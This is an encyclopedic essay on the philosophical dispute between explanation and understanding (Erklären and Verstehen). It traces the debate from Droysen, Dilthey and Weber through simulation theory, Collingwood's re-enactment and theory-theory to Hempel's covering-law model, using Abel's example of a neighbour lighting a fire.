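# Explanation and understanding: whether simulating another mind tells us why it acted

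## What is the difference between explaining and understanding?

Explanation and understanding, in German *Erklären* and *Verstehen*, are two ways of accounting for what happens. To explain an event, in this sense, is to say which laws, causes or mechanisms brought it about. To understand an action is to grasp what it meant to the person who did it. Several nineteenth-century German historians and philosophers held that we need explanation to study nature and understanding to study human life, and concluded that history and the social sciences need their own method. Their opponents, above all the Positivists, held that all sciences use the same kind of explanation.

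The sociologist Theodore Abel gave this example in 1948. The temperature drops, and an observer sees his neighbour leave his desk, chop wood and light a fire. A physiologist could explain that the room loses heat, nerve endings in the neighbour's skin respond, and his nervous system produces movements that end in a warmer room. A statistician could report that people who own a hearth mostly light it when the temperature falls below a certain point, that this man owns one, and that the temperature fell. Neither has to ask what the fire was for. The observer could instead consider the neighbour's own point of view. He felt cold, wanted to go on working in comfort, believed that a fire would warm the room, and had no wood ready, so chopping wood was the sensible thing to do. An observer who has been cold himself sees this at once.

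The two accounts of the fire are compatible, though both could be false. If the neighbour had lit it to burn some letters, on a day that happened to be cold, the observer would have seen the same movements and found his own story of a chilly man at a desk just as convincing. Abel considered cases like this and, according to *Dialogism, Verstehen meeting or mis-meeting?*, concluded that *Verstehen* was only a heuristic, a way to arrive at hypotheses but not to confirm them. *The Operation Called Verstehen* (1972), a later paper with the same title as Abel's, reports that the logical positivists and their successors mostly shared his low opinion of it.

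### Droysen and Dilthey

The contrast between explaining and understanding goes back to the historian Johann Gustav Droysen's *Grundriss der Historik* ("Outline of the Principles of History") of 1858 and to a book that the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey published in 1883. *The erklären-verstehen controversy in the philosophy of the natural and human sciences* (Apel 1982) names their opponents as Auguste Comte, Henry Thomas Buckle and John Stuart Mill, who wanted to apply the methods of natural science to the study of society. For Droysen, to explain something was to derive it as the conclusion of an inference. In a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, he declared that historical research "does not want to explain" but to understand. On his definition, anyone who deduces the neighbour's fire from a thermometer reading and a rule about cold weather has explained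 the fire but has not done historical research.

Droysen's remark sets a field of study apart, and Dilthey, in *Introduction to the Human Sciences*, tried to show why it is separate. He grouped history, law, economics, politics, theology and the study of literature and art under the name *Geisteswissenschaften*, "human sciences". He chose the word partly because readers already knew it from the German translation of *System of Logic* by Mill, an opponent of the tradition. Dilthey objected that the positivists had based their idea of science on natural science alone and then used it to decide which studies count as sciences. Some of them had refused to count history as the great historians wrote it.

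Dilthey's argument starts from the claim that people know bodies through the senses but know willing, feeling and judging from inside. Nobody, he wrote, can claim to make Goethe's life more intelligible by deriving his passions and poetry from the structure of his brain. But Dilthey saw that the failure to derive thoughts from a description of matter does not rule out a natural science of thoughts. Nobody can derive the blueness of blue light from its frequency either, yet physicists still deal with colour by calculation. On his account, an independent human science begins only where the relations among mental facts differ from the uniformities that connect physical processes. He pointed to the unity of consciousness and the spontaneity of the will as evidence that they do. A reader who doubts that the will is spontaneous in the way Dilthey supposed has been given little reason to accept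 this boundary between the human and natural sciences.

Dilthey still thought the human sciences depended partly on nature, and he called the division between them and the natural sciences relative. States decide on wars for political reasons but fight them with weapons, so the theory of war depends mainly on physical conditions. Music theory rests partly on the laws of sound. Dilthey also left room for causal laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008), he thought scholars might find laws of economic growth, scientific progress or literary development, each holding within its own limited system, and he rejected only the hope of a single law for all of history.

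In fact, Dilthey had at first wanted laws, and as late as his *Poetics* of 1887 he proposed three for how a poet's imagination transforms images. He worked out the contrast between explaining and understanding only in 1894, in an essay called "Ideas for a Descriptive and Analytic Psychology". There he argued against a kind of psychology that tries to build mental life out of simple elements, such as single impressions. Dilthey objected that this introduces a hypothesis where none is needed. A physicist observes two events and has to suppose a connection between them, but in a person's own mental life the connection is part of the experience. When Abel's neighbour feels a chill and walks to the woodpile, he does not have to infer that the two are related. This is the point of Dilthey's often quoted sentence, "We explain nature, but understand the life of the soul." He added that explaining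 takes only the intellect, while understanding also takes feeling and willing.

Dilthey's 1894 essay had a mixed reception. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus replied that Dilthey still relied on hypotheses and that his descriptive psychology hardly differed from the explanatory kind. Dilthey answered that he had never meant to remove hypotheses from psychology, only from its foundations. This is a fair answer, but it is also a large concession, because a psychologist who goes beyond description must again propose explanations that may turn out false. Dilthey's argument also covers only the connections that a person finds in his own experience, and the observer across the road has no such access to his neighbour's experience.

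Later writers often mistake Dilthey's "understanding" for empathy, but he seldom used the German word for empathy, *Einfühlung*. According to the article on empathy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that word belonged to aesthetics until Theodor Lipps, a philosopher nearly twenty years younger than Dilthey, made it central to the human sciences, and the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced "empathy" into English as a translation only in 1909. In his 1890 ethics lectures, Dilthey did discuss related feelings, such as pity and feeling-with (*Mitempfindung*), but he considered them superficial compared with a more basic solidarity among people.

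These authors did not expect a historian to learn why people acted simply by imagining himself in their place, and supposing that they did is the other mistake. Droysen and Friedrich Schleiermacher, the theologian whose theory of interpretation influenced both Droysen and Dilthey, also wanted the historian to test whether the sources were reliable and to find out how people used words at the time. Dilthey moved further away from the idea that imagination was enough during his last decade.

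### Expressions and institutions

Dilthey's view began to change in 1900 with an essay on the rise of hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. In 1894 he had taken inner experience as the secure starting point. Now he wrote that inner experience alone could never make him aware of his own individuality, since he learned what was peculiar to him only by comparing himself with others. We know others only from outside, through what they say, make and do. So even to know himself, a person has to interpret his own expressions much as a stranger would.

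Ten years later, in *The Formation of the Historical World in the Human Sciences*, Dilthey went further and argued that the "inside" an interpreter reaches need not be anyone's state of mind. A reader of a law book wants to know how the law regulates people's dealings with one another, and does not learn this by finding out what the legislators were thinking. He thought that a play's plot and mood likewise form a structure that can be separated from the poet who created it.

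Dilthey thought people can understand things from outside because they grow up among shared meanings, which he called "objective spirit", a term he took from Hegel. A child understands a square planted with trees or a room with chairs arranged in it because people in that community have given each thing its place. In Dilthey's example of an action, someone picks up a hammer near some nails and boards, and we may assume that he wants to put the boards together. If he does this in a large workshop, he is probably a carpenter, which tells us something about his livelihood but little more. By the same reasoning, the observer in Abel's similar example who sees an axe, a log and a chimney already knows roughly what his neighbour is doing before he imagines feeling cold.

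Such ordinary understanding works by analogy, and it fails when something does not fit. The interpreter then has to look for a wider context and reason by induction. A scholar puzzled by a line in a poem may find that it alludes to a classical work or meets a technical requirement of the genre. If not, he can consult the author's other writings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dilthey, the interpreter makes claims about the author's psychology only as a last resort. Dilthey called reliving the highest form of understanding, but he meant something more modest than entering another mind. A reader who follows a lyric poem verse by verse relives an experience that the poet gives to an ideal speaker, which may not be the experience that moved the poet to write.

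This later position is much more defensible than the slogan of 1894, because the interpreter's evidence is now public and other people can dispute it. But it leaves open how to choose between two readings that both fit the context. For example, the axe and the chimney fit both a man who is cold and a man who has letters to burn.

### Weber's two requirements

Max Weber took up this difficulty in *Definition of Sociology*, published in 1921, the year after his death. He inherited the distinction between explaining and understanding from Dilthey through the philosophers Wilhelm Windelband and Heinrich Rickert, but he did not treat the two as rivals. He defined sociology as the interpretation of social action in order to explain its course and effects causally, which makes understanding a step toward explanation.

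Weber also used the example of a man chopping wood with an axe. We understand by direct observation that he is chopping wood, but to understand why, we have to know his motive. He may be working for a wage, stocking up on firewood for himself, taking some recreation or working off a fit of rage. Each of these motives places the chopping in a wider sequence that makes sense of it, and Weber was willing to call this kind of understanding an explanation of what the man did.

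An interpretation that makes perfect sense may still be false. Weber wrote that it remains no more than a "peculiarly plausible hypothesis" until someone compares it with the course of events. He pointed out that people conceal their motives from themselves, so even an honest report has limited value. Actions that look the same may spring from different or even opposite motives. People also often have conflicting motives, and though each is intelligible, an observer can't know in advance which is stronger. If Abel's neighbour had put on a coat and stayed at his desk, the observer would have understood that too, by supposing that he had work to finish. A method that would have made equal sense of the opposite action cannot by itself explain why this one occurred.

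Weber therefore set two requirements for an interpretation. It is adequate on the level of meaning when its parts fit together in a way that we recognise as typical, given our usual habits of thought and feeling. It is causally adequate when experience gives us grounds for thinking that events of this kind will probably happen the same way again. In his example of a sum, the solution that is correct by our current rules of arithmetic is adequate in meaning. How likely people are to get the sum right, or to make one of the usual mistakes, is a causal question, and we can't infer the answer from the rules of arithmetic. For Weber, a regularity that makes no sense to us remains an incomprehensible statistic, however exactly we measure it, and even the most convincing interpretation has no causal significance until there is some evidence that people tend to act that way.

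The evidence varies widely in quality. Weber's example of a well-supported explanation was Gresham's Law, the rule that bad money drives out good. Where two coins pass at the same face value, people spend the one with less metal in it and hoard the other. The reasoning is easy to follow, and figures on the disappearance of undervalued coin support it. His example of a poorly supported explanation was a theory of Eduard Meyer, a historian of antiquity, that the Greek victories over Persia at Marathon, Salamis and Plataea shaped the later culture of Greece and the West. The only direct check is to look at how the Persians behaved where they did win, in Jerusalem, Egypt and Asia Minor, and Weber admitted that this could not fully settle the question. Often the historian can only run an "imaginary experiment", leaving out one motive and working out what the person would probably have done without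 it, a procedure Weber called dangerous and uncertain. So his second requirement is easiest to meet for types of action that many people repeat, and hardest for the single decisions that historians most want to explain. The neighbour falls in between, since the observer can wait for other cold days and for mild ones.

Weber thought that putting oneself in the agent's place is a great help in understanding an action, but not a requirement. He wrote that "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar."

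### Three questions in one

People who argue over explanation and understanding are often arguing about different things. Feest (2010), in *Historical Perspectives on Erklären and Verstehen*, remarks that the dichotomy seems slightly dated but still appears in separate debates in current philosophy, such as whether reasons are causes and whether social science needs a special kind of access to its subject. These disagreements involve at least three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

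Explaining and understanding may differ in what they apply to. A thermostat switches the heating on when the temperature falls, much as Abel's neighbour responds to the cold, but the neighbour has a view of his situation and a purpose. Dilthey and Weber both thought that this difference matters, though neither based it on a division of the world into two substances. Weber held that we can observe and generalise about the behaviour of cells but cannot understand it in his sense, and that we can understand a machine only through the purposes for which people make and use it.

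One might hold that purposes are peculiar things but that the method for studying them is the ordinary scientific one. Windelband instead drew the line by method alone. In an 1894 lecture he separated sciences that seek laws from studies that describe unique patterns, which put psychology among the natural sciences even though it studies the mind. Dilthey objected that linguists and economists also look for laws and that many natural scientists describe particulars. The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood later made the boldest claim for a separate method, that a historian has to re-enact the agent's thought by thinking it again in his own mind. Weber thought that we get our hypotheses about people in a way that has no counterpart in the study of cells, but that we have to check them as we check any others.

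Weber and the philosopher Carl Hempel, the best-known critic of *Verstehen*, would disagree about whether understanding gives us a different kind of knowledge. Imagine two observers who predict the neighbour's fires equally well. One has a table of temperatures and dates, while the other knows that the man dislikes the cold and means to go on writing. Weber believed that the second observer has something the natural sciences never provide, but that his results are more hypothetical and fragmentary as a consequence. Hempel would have asked what this knowledge contributes to explaining the fire, other than a regularity about what people do when they are cold. Adding to the confusion, epistemologists now also use "understanding" for a grasp of how things depend on one another. In that sense a physicist understands a pendulum, even though it has no point of view to take up.

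## How is simulating another mind supposed to work?

The nineteenth-century authors were rather vague about how an observer takes up another person's point of view. Philosophers have described it in more detail since 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper arguing that people understand one another by simulation, which means using one's own mind as a model of another person's by imagining that person's situation, beliefs and desires. According to the encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory*, its present defenders want to describe how ordinary people work out what somebody thinks or will do next and, unlike Dilthey, make no claim about the proper method of history or social science. Their description still matters to the older dispute, because we need to know the steps of a procedure to judge how far to trust it.

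### From the situation to the action

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, set out the simulation procedure more fully than its defenders had, although they thought people do not use it. They begin with an engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed. She can calculate the answer from an aerodynamics textbook, or put a model in a wind tunnel and watch. Imagining the model in the wind tunnel would not help her much, because what she imagines will depend on what she already knows about planes. Someone who wants to predict what another person will do is better off, because he can experiment with a working human mind, his own.

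A person's mind normally takes in his beliefs and desires, reaches a decision and passes it on to whatever controls the muscles. Suppose he can disconnect this last stage and also feed in beliefs and desires that he does not have. He will then reach a decision that he does not carry out, and he can use it to predict what someone with those beliefs and desires would do. Simulation theorists call this running the decision-making system "off-line".

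To simulate Abel's neighbour on the cold day, while he is still at his desk, an observer first collects facts about his situation. The room is getting colder, there is a hearth but no chopped wood, and the man has been writing all morning. Next the observer imagines being cold, wanting to go on writing and believing that a fire would warm the room. Gordon insists that the observer also has to adjust for any differences between the two men, rather than just picture himself at the other man's desk. If the neighbour grew up somewhere much colder, the observer has to imagine minding the cold less than he himself would.

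The observer also has to set aside what he alone knows or wants. Suppose he can see from across the road that a bird's nest is blocking the neighbour's chimney, but the neighbour doesn't know. If the observer includes the nest in his simulation, he will wrongly predict that the neighbour will put on a coat. Young children make this kind of mistake. *The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies, 1994) describes an experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner in which a puppet called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a box, and his mother moves it to a cupboard while he is out. When asked where Maxi would look for it, five-year-olds pointed to the box, while children between three and four pointed to the cupboard.

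Once the observer has adopted the neighbour's beliefs and desires and set aside his own, he reasons as he ordinarily would. He decides to chop some wood but doesn't act on the decision. Gordon thinks that we predict our own behaviour in the same way. A man who wonders what he would do if he heard footsteps in the basement imagines the sound, keeps his other beliefs, including that such a sound probably means an intruder, and sees what he decides. Predicting the neighbour's behaviour takes one more step, in which the observer attributes his own decision to the neighbour and expects him to chop wood.

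The observer never needed a rule about what cold people with hearths usually do. But Alvin Goldman, who joined Gordon and Heal in defending simulation in 1989, named two conditions for success. The simulator has to start from the same mental states as the other person, or relevantly similar ones, and the process that follows has to be relevantly similar too. The five steps do not check either condition, so an observer whose reasoning differs from his neighbour's will still reach a decision and will not notice that anything went wrong.

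### From the action back to the motive

A historian usually knows the action already and wants to find the motive. Many different motives lead to the same decision, so he cannot simply run the simulation backwards from the action. Instead he guesses a motive, runs the simulation forwards and checks whether it produces the action. Stich and Nichols illustrate this with a stranger who walks up to a restaurant table and addresses the diners in a foreign language. He may think they speak nothing else and have a question for them, or he may want to impress them or make them laugh. When simulated with a suitable belief, each motive leads to a decision to speak the language, so each could explain what he did.

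To choose among them, the diners need to know more about the stranger. If he is dour, he is probably not joking. They also need to know what he could see, because a rude gesture might have provoked him if it was made in front of his face, but not behind his back.

The observer at the window has seen his neighbour chop wood and light a fire. He imagines being cold and wanting to write, and finds that he would go to the woodpile too. Weber's fit of rage would also explain the chopping, but not the fire afterwards. Wanting to burn some letters would explain the fire, but a few sticks would be enough for that, so an armful of logs makes the cold a more likely motive. If the man had carried in two sticks and a bundle of paper, the observer would have favoured the letters. With details like these, backward simulation can distinguish quite well between possible motives.

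Often the observer lacks this information, and several candidate explanations remain. Goldman thought that interpreters then assume the other person is like themselves and attribute the beliefs they themselves find natural. Gordon proposed a "principle of least pretending", by which we prefer the candidate that departs least from our own view of the world. This is probably a fair description of what people do, but it gives little reason to think they get the right answer. An observer who has often been cold and never had a letter to hide will settle on the cold because his own past makes it easier to imagine, but his past has no bearing on the neighbour's motive.

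### Lipps and the argument from analogy

Theodor Lipps, who made empathy central to the human sciences, argued against John Stuart Mill's account of how we know that other people have minds at all. On Mill's account, an observer who sees his neighbour shiver reasons as follows. When I shiver, it is because I feel cold. His behaviour is like mine, so it probably has a similar cause. Therefore he feels cold. Lipps thought that we take up another person's state of mind far more directly than this.

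The familiar objection to this argument is that it generalises from a single case. Lipps published a more basic objection in 1907, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on empathy. The argument assumes that there could be another mind like mine, and Lipps did not see how anyone could get that idea from it. If the only anger I have ever encountered is my own, then to infer yours I must think of an anger that is just like mine but belongs to an "I" that is not me. However similar our bodies are, that similarity cannot give me this entirely new thought.

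Lipps's alternative was inner imitation. When we see an angry face, we have an inborn tendency to copy it, even if our own face does not visibly move. This tendency arouses the feeling that normally goes with such a face. Since our attention is on the other person, we do not notice that the feeling has arisen in us, and we seem to see the anger in his face. Lipps believed that this is how we recognise every mental activity that takes effort. Inner imitation is much quicker than the procedure that Gordon and Goldman describe, because the observer does not have to collect facts or try out motives. But it also reveals less. By watching his neighbour hunch his shoulders, the observer might feel a trace of the man's chill, but he would learn nothing about any letters.

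Edith Stein and Max Scheler, philosophers of the next generation, accepted Lipps's attack on analogy but rejected his alternative. If I am directly acquainted only with my own feelings, then the anger I feel when I see your face is also mine, and Lipps never explained why taking it for yours is more than projection. Scheler held that we perceive other people's feelings in their faces, gestures and tone of voice without having to reproduce them. Ludwig Wittgenstein later traced the difficulty to an assumption about what mental words mean. If I learned what anger is purely by feeling it, I can't make sense of an anger I don't feel, even by imitating your face.

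Mirror neurons have revived interest in Lipps. Neuroscientists use the term for an overlap between the brain areas that are active when a person performs an action and those that are active when he watches someone else perform it, and they have found similar overlaps for emotion, touch and pain. Simulation theorists take this as evidence of inner imitation. Gergely Csibra and Gregory Hickok reply that the mirroring may come after the brain has already recognised what the other person is doing, and so cannot be the source of that recognition. The match is also incomplete. Jean Decety argues that the response to another person's pain registers a threat to avoid and does not capture what the pain feels like, and other studies have found that the response varies with how close the observer feels to the sufferer and whether he thinks the pain is deserved. People also rely on different brain areas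 when they work out someone's beliefs and reasons. So the findings bear on how an observer recognises an action, such as his neighbour reaching for an axe, but hardly at all on how he works out the reason for it.

Patients with brain damage provide better evidence for Lipps's view. Goldman and Chandra Sripada reviewed studies of people who had lost the normal experience of fear, disgust or anger. These patients also had trouble recognising the same emotion in other people's faces, although they still understood what the emotion was. According to *Simulation Theory*, a simulation theorist would expect the two losses to occur together, while someone who thinks we read faces by applying general knowledge can't readily explain why they do.

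### Collingwood's re-enactment

R. G. Collingwood's version of simulation deals with thoughts and mostly leaves out feelings. In *The Idea of History* (1946), he distinguished the outside of an event from its inside. The outside is what can be described in terms of bodies and their movements, such as Caesar crossing the Rubicon with his men on a certain date. The inside is what can be described only in terms of thought, such as Caesar's defiance of the law of the Republic. A historian begins with the outside, because he has evidence of it, but his aim is to find the thought that the event expressed. For Abel's neighbour, the outside is the swing of the axe and the rising temperature, and the inside is his plan to keep warm while he writes.

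The historian reaches the inside of an action by re-enacting the agent's thought. Collingwood's example is a scholar reading an edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman imperial laws. Besides translating the words, the scholar has to see the situation the emperor faced, consider the alternatives, and go through the reasons for choosing this course. He judges the reasoning as he follows it, and he works from documents throughout. Retz adds in *Empathy and History* that the philosophers who took up Collingwood's ideas in the 1950s kept his account of historical knowledge but dropped his claim that it has no real boundary with metaphysics, so later debates use a somewhat reduced version of his view.

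Collingwood argued that a scholar today can think the very thought an emperor had centuries ago, against the obvious objection that the scholar can have at best a copy. He used an example from geometry. Euclid thought that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal. If I now think so too, it would be odd to say that I merely have a thought resembling his, even though I don't share what he felt and saw while thinking it. I can stop thinking about the theorem and return to the same thought an hour later, and Collingwood saw no reason why the same thought could not also recur in another person after a gap.

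This is convincing as long as "the same thought" means the same conclusion, drawn for the same reasons. Collingwood made the stronger claim that the act of thinking is itself the same, which is harder to accept and which a historian does not seem to need. Euclid is also a favourable example, because he wrote out his premises and anyone can check them. Collingwood accepted that nobody can re-enact a bare sensation. On his view, the observer can think through the neighbour's reasons for lighting a fire but cannot bring back the chill that started him thinking, whereas Lipps would have said almost the opposite.

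### Goldman, Gordon and Heal

In *Interpretation psychologized* (1989), Goldman asked how ordinary people actually arrive at their judgments about one another, and complained that philosophers had not been psychological enough about it. He divided the process into three stages. A person first runs a simulation and ends up in some imagined state. The person then looks inward and classifies that state, for instance as a decision to fetch wood. Finally, the person judges that the other is in a state of the same kind.

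Goldman drew support from a question about two travellers that Kahneman and Tversky (1982) put to people in *The simulation heuristic*. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a limousine to the airport to catch different flights scheduled to leave at the same time. They get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after the scheduled departure. Mr Crane learns that his plane left on time, and Mr Tees that his was delayed and left only five minutes ago. When asked which of them is more upset, 96 per cent of respondents said Mr Tees. Goldman doubted that nearly everyone has a principle that settles such a case. He found it more plausible that the respondents imagined being each man in turn and compared how they felt.

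They may have done so, but the result does not show that they did. Most people have heard that a near miss is frustrating, and could have answered from that alone. Because the two travellers are fictional, the figure also measures only how far people agree, not how accurate they are. Kahneman and Tversky were themselves studying how people mentally undo past events, and a five-minute delay is easier to imagine away than a thirty-minute one.

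Gordon objects to Goldman's three stages on other grounds. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (2025), he argues that they amount to the old argument from analogy, in which I first identify my own state of mind and then infer that yours is similar. His alternative is closer to what an actor does with a part. The observer imagines the scene from the neighbour's position, so that "I" refers to the neighbour and "now" to the moment when the neighbour gets up, rather than asking what he himself would do at the neighbour's desk and transferring the answer. Any decision the observer reaches is then already the neighbour's, so he has nothing to infer.

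The difficulty is that an observer does not literally become the neighbour he simulates. According to *Simulation Theory*, an observer who reaches a decision in imagination does not yet believe anything about the neighbour. To form such a belief, the observer has to recognise which decision he has reached and ascribe it to the neighbour, and Gordon wanted to avoid both steps.

Gordon's recent work offers a way around this, because he no longer has us start from ourselves. He suggests that when we plan our own actions, our brains work with facts about the world without labelling them as ours or anyone else's. We use the same unlabelled facts to make sense of other people. We say that a woman stepped aside because there was a puddle, without mentioning that she believed there was one. We need to remove the puddle from the facts a person is acting on only when, for example, he is staring at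 his phone and walks into it. If he holds a false belief, we also add a supposed fact in place of the real one. Likewise, the cold room by itself explains why Abel's neighbour lit a fire, and his beliefs would matter only if, say, he had misread the thermometer and the room was warm.

Gordon recommends this account mainly because a brain that reuses its own planning system does not have to store a separate theory of how people plan. But the brain may well work less efficiently than that. He also reports that Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, who developed a theory-based model of how people infer goals from behaviour, acknowledge that a simulation-based model would fit their data just as well. If so, their data do not favour either account over the other.

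According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), Heal holds that simulation has a substantial role in how we understand other people's thinking, and that we can know this a priori, without experiment. She calls this kind of simulation "co-cognition". When we think about someone else's thoughts, we use thoughts with the same content. To work out what the neighbour will conclude from finding no chopped wood, the observer has to think about wood and fires, just as the neighbour does.

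Heal's claim is compatible with almost any account of how the brain works, as she thinks it should be. She imagines a person with two decision-making mechanisms that follow the same principles, one for real beliefs and desires and the other for imagined ones. His imagined decisions would still match other people's real ones, although he would not be taking his own decision-making off-line. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft reply that one mechanism is more economical than two, and that having two would make it hard to explain how people mix real beliefs with imagined ones, as they clearly do. These are good reasons to think that our minds contain only one such mechanism, but they do not affect Heal's point, which is about what we should count as simulation.

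Others have tried to define simulation exactly. Resemblance alone is not enough. If Lisa is looking at a banana and I picture one, my mental image resembles her experience, but her experience also resembles my image, and she is not simulating me. Goldman therefore required that resembling the other state be one of the simulating state's functions. Susan Hurley pointed out that a person could produce such an image by applying detailed knowledge of how vision works, which would be theorising, and she proposed defining simulation as the reuse of a mental mechanism. But someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge also reuses his visual system, and he is not simulating Lisa's view of a banana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore combines the two conditions, so that one state simulates another if it resembles the other and comes from a secondary use of the kind of mechanism whose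 ordinary use produced the other. By this test, an observer who predicts the fire from a proverb about cold men and warm hearths has not simulated anyone, even if his prediction is correct.

### Theory-theory and the suspension bridge

According to theory-theory, the main rival view, we all understand one another in roughly the way this last observer does. On this view, we know many generalisations about how people's surroundings, beliefs, desires and actions are related, and we apply them without noticing. One might be that a thirsty person who believes there is a drink in the refrigerator will go to the refrigerator. The standard comparison is with grammar. Speakers hear at once that a sentence is wrong, though few of them can state the rule, and many linguists conclude that speakers know the rules tacitly. Stich and Nichols, who defend theory-theory, use "theory" to mean any stored body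 of information about minds, whether or not it consists of sentences or rules.

Goldman thought it suspicious that philosophers who try to write these generalisations down come up with so few, most of them vague or inaccurate. He also wondered how children could have mastered such a theory by the age of about five, and how they could all arrive at the same one. Stich and Nichols point out that the same is true of grammar. After thirty years of effort, linguists had not produced a good grammar of any language, yet small children learn the language around them quickly and in much the same form. This rebuts both arguments, but it does not show that we have a theory of other minds. The mistakes children make about where Maxi will look don't show this either, because the children may not yet have the concept of a false belief, or they may not yet be able to imagine a situation so different from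 their own. Davies judged that both sides could account for the results.

Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulation is itself a way of applying a theory. If I make believe that I am a suspension bridge and ask what I will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind will depend on how much I know about the physics of suspension bridges. Dennett asked why making believe that I am another person should be any different. On this view, the observer who seems to be looking at the fire from his neighbour's side is really consulting his beliefs about people in cold rooms.

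Goldman replied that there are two kinds of simulation. Pretending to be a bridge is theory-driven, because a person has no internal process that resembles a bridge's swaying and has to rely on what he knows about bridges. But a simulation can also be driven by a process like the one it models. The observer makes decisions without knowing how he makes them, and if he feeds the neighbour's beliefs and desires into that same process, he should arrive at much the same decision. He needs no theory of decision-making for this, just as an engineer can watch a model in a wind tunnel without calculating the airflow. This is a good answer to the claim that simulation must rest on a theory. It doesn't show that people actually simulate in this way, and the observer can't find out by examining himself, because both kinds of process may be largely unconscious.

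The philosopher Jerry Fodor complicates the dispute because he believes that we make even our own decisions by consulting an internal theory of how to decide. If he is right, an observer who takes his decision-making off-line is still using a theory. Stich and Nichols concede this case to their opponents, because what they deny is that we use our own decision-making at all to predict other people. They think we rely on information stored elsewhere in the mind. Experiments might settle this version of the dispute, above all by examining the mistakes people make.

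Both sides have since moved towards a compromise. Goldman came to accept that some judgments about other people involve no simulation and that others combine it with general knowledge. Nichols and Stich acknowledged in 2003 that people handle certain tasks by something like simulation. A young observer might use his own reasoning to work out that an elderly neighbour who feels cold would go to the woodpile, but rely on what he has heard about old people to judge how cold the man feels.

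## Why did the Positivists deny that reliving an action explains it?

The older positivists, Comte and Mill, wanted to study society with concepts that had worked in physical science, such as succession, coexistence and cause and effect. According to Martindale's *Verstehen*, they rejected any appeal to hidden essences or transcendent principles behind social events.

The detailed case against reliving came from the logical empiricists of the twentieth century. Many of them belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists that included the sociologist and economist Otto Neurath. Carl Hempel studied in Berlin with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and spent the autumn of 1929 with the Circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* explains that the movement at first held that a sentence about the world is meaningful only if it reports an observation or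 follows from a finite set of such reports. Hempel showed that this test was too strict, because it also made scientific laws meaningless. But he still required that observation be able to count against a claim, and several of his objections to reliving depend on this requirement.

### The covering-law model

Hempel set out his view of explanation in a 1942 article, "The Function of General Laws in History", and developed it with Paul Oppenheim in "Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (1948). The 1948 paper begins with the example of a thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury drops slightly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. This explanation contains statements about the particular case, such as that the tube is made of glass and partly filled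 with mercury, and general laws about how glass and mercury expand. Together they entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

The general form is:

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (statements of the prior conditions)

L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)

Therefore E (a description of the event)

Philosophers came to call this the covering-law model, a name Hempel (1962) himself used in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*. An explanation must meet four conditions: E must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include at least one general law that the derivation needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong evidence for the premises, but then an account could be a correct explanation for some years and stop being one when new evidence appeared. They also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical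 form, so an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had the premises in time could have predicted the event.

We can write out the case of Abel's neighbour in this form:

- C₁: The neighbour felt cold.
- C₂: He believed that the best way to get warm was to chop wood and light a fire.
- C₃: He was able to do both.
- C₄: He did not want anything else more that would have kept him from doing so.
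- L₁: Anyone who feels cold wants to get warm.
- L₂: Anyone who wants something does what he believes is the best way to get it, provided that he is able to and does not want anything conflicting more.
- E: The neighbour chopped wood and lit a fire.

Hempel and Oppenheim accepted the neighbour's wishes and beliefs as prior conditions that help explain his action. His desire for a warm room exists before he picks up the axe, even if the room never gets warm. They therefore rejected some philosophers' argument that a purpose lies in the future and so cannot work like an ordinary cause. They also thought a desire could explain an action even though nobody can observe it directly. Physicists test indirectly for the invisible electric charges that make two metal spheres attract each other, and a psychologist can test for a motive through what a person says or through slips of the tongue. The logical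 empiricists thus agreed that motives explain actions, and denied only that an observer explains anything by imagining that he shares the motive.

The Positivists also rejected two familiar reasons for thinking that laws cannot cover human action. The first was that every human event is unique. They replied that every physical event is unique too, and that applying the law that friction produces heat requires only another case of friction, not an identical one. The second was that a person's reactions depend on his past. They replied that the magnetisation of a piece of iron also depends on its past, and physicists have found laws for that. These replies show that there could be laws of human action, but not that anyone has found them.

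The laws are the weakest part of the explanation of the neighbour's behaviour. L₁ is false of people who enjoy feeling cold. L₂ seems safer only because of its final clause. If the neighbour had stayed at his desk, we could have said that he wanted something else more, and if we always allow this answer, no behaviour will count against the law. In 1965 Hempel made much the same complaint about the social sciences, objecting that evidence can never refute a hypothesis qualified by "all other factors being equal" (Buzzoni 2024, *Carl G. Hempel*). To meet the condition of testability, we would need a separate way of finding out what the neighbour wanted most, such as asking him beforehand.

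Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that many explanations fall short of their model. One example concerns American cotton prices, which fell so sharply in the autumn of 1946 that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago closed for a time. Newspapers traced the fall to a large speculator who began selling because he feared he held too much cotton, and to smaller speculators who panicked and followed him. This explanation relies on the law of supply and demand and on regularities in how people protect their money, which nobody could state precisely. In 1942, Hempel had called such an account an "explanation sketch", which further research has to fill in. It is hard to think of a historical event for which historians have completed such a sketch.

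### Explaining without reliving

In a 1942 article, Hempel argued that a historian who cannot feel his way into the mind of a paranoid figure may still be able to explain some of that person's actions from the principles of abnormal psychology. Hempel and Oppenheim extended the point to people from very different cultures and concluded that empathy is "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition" for explaining an action.

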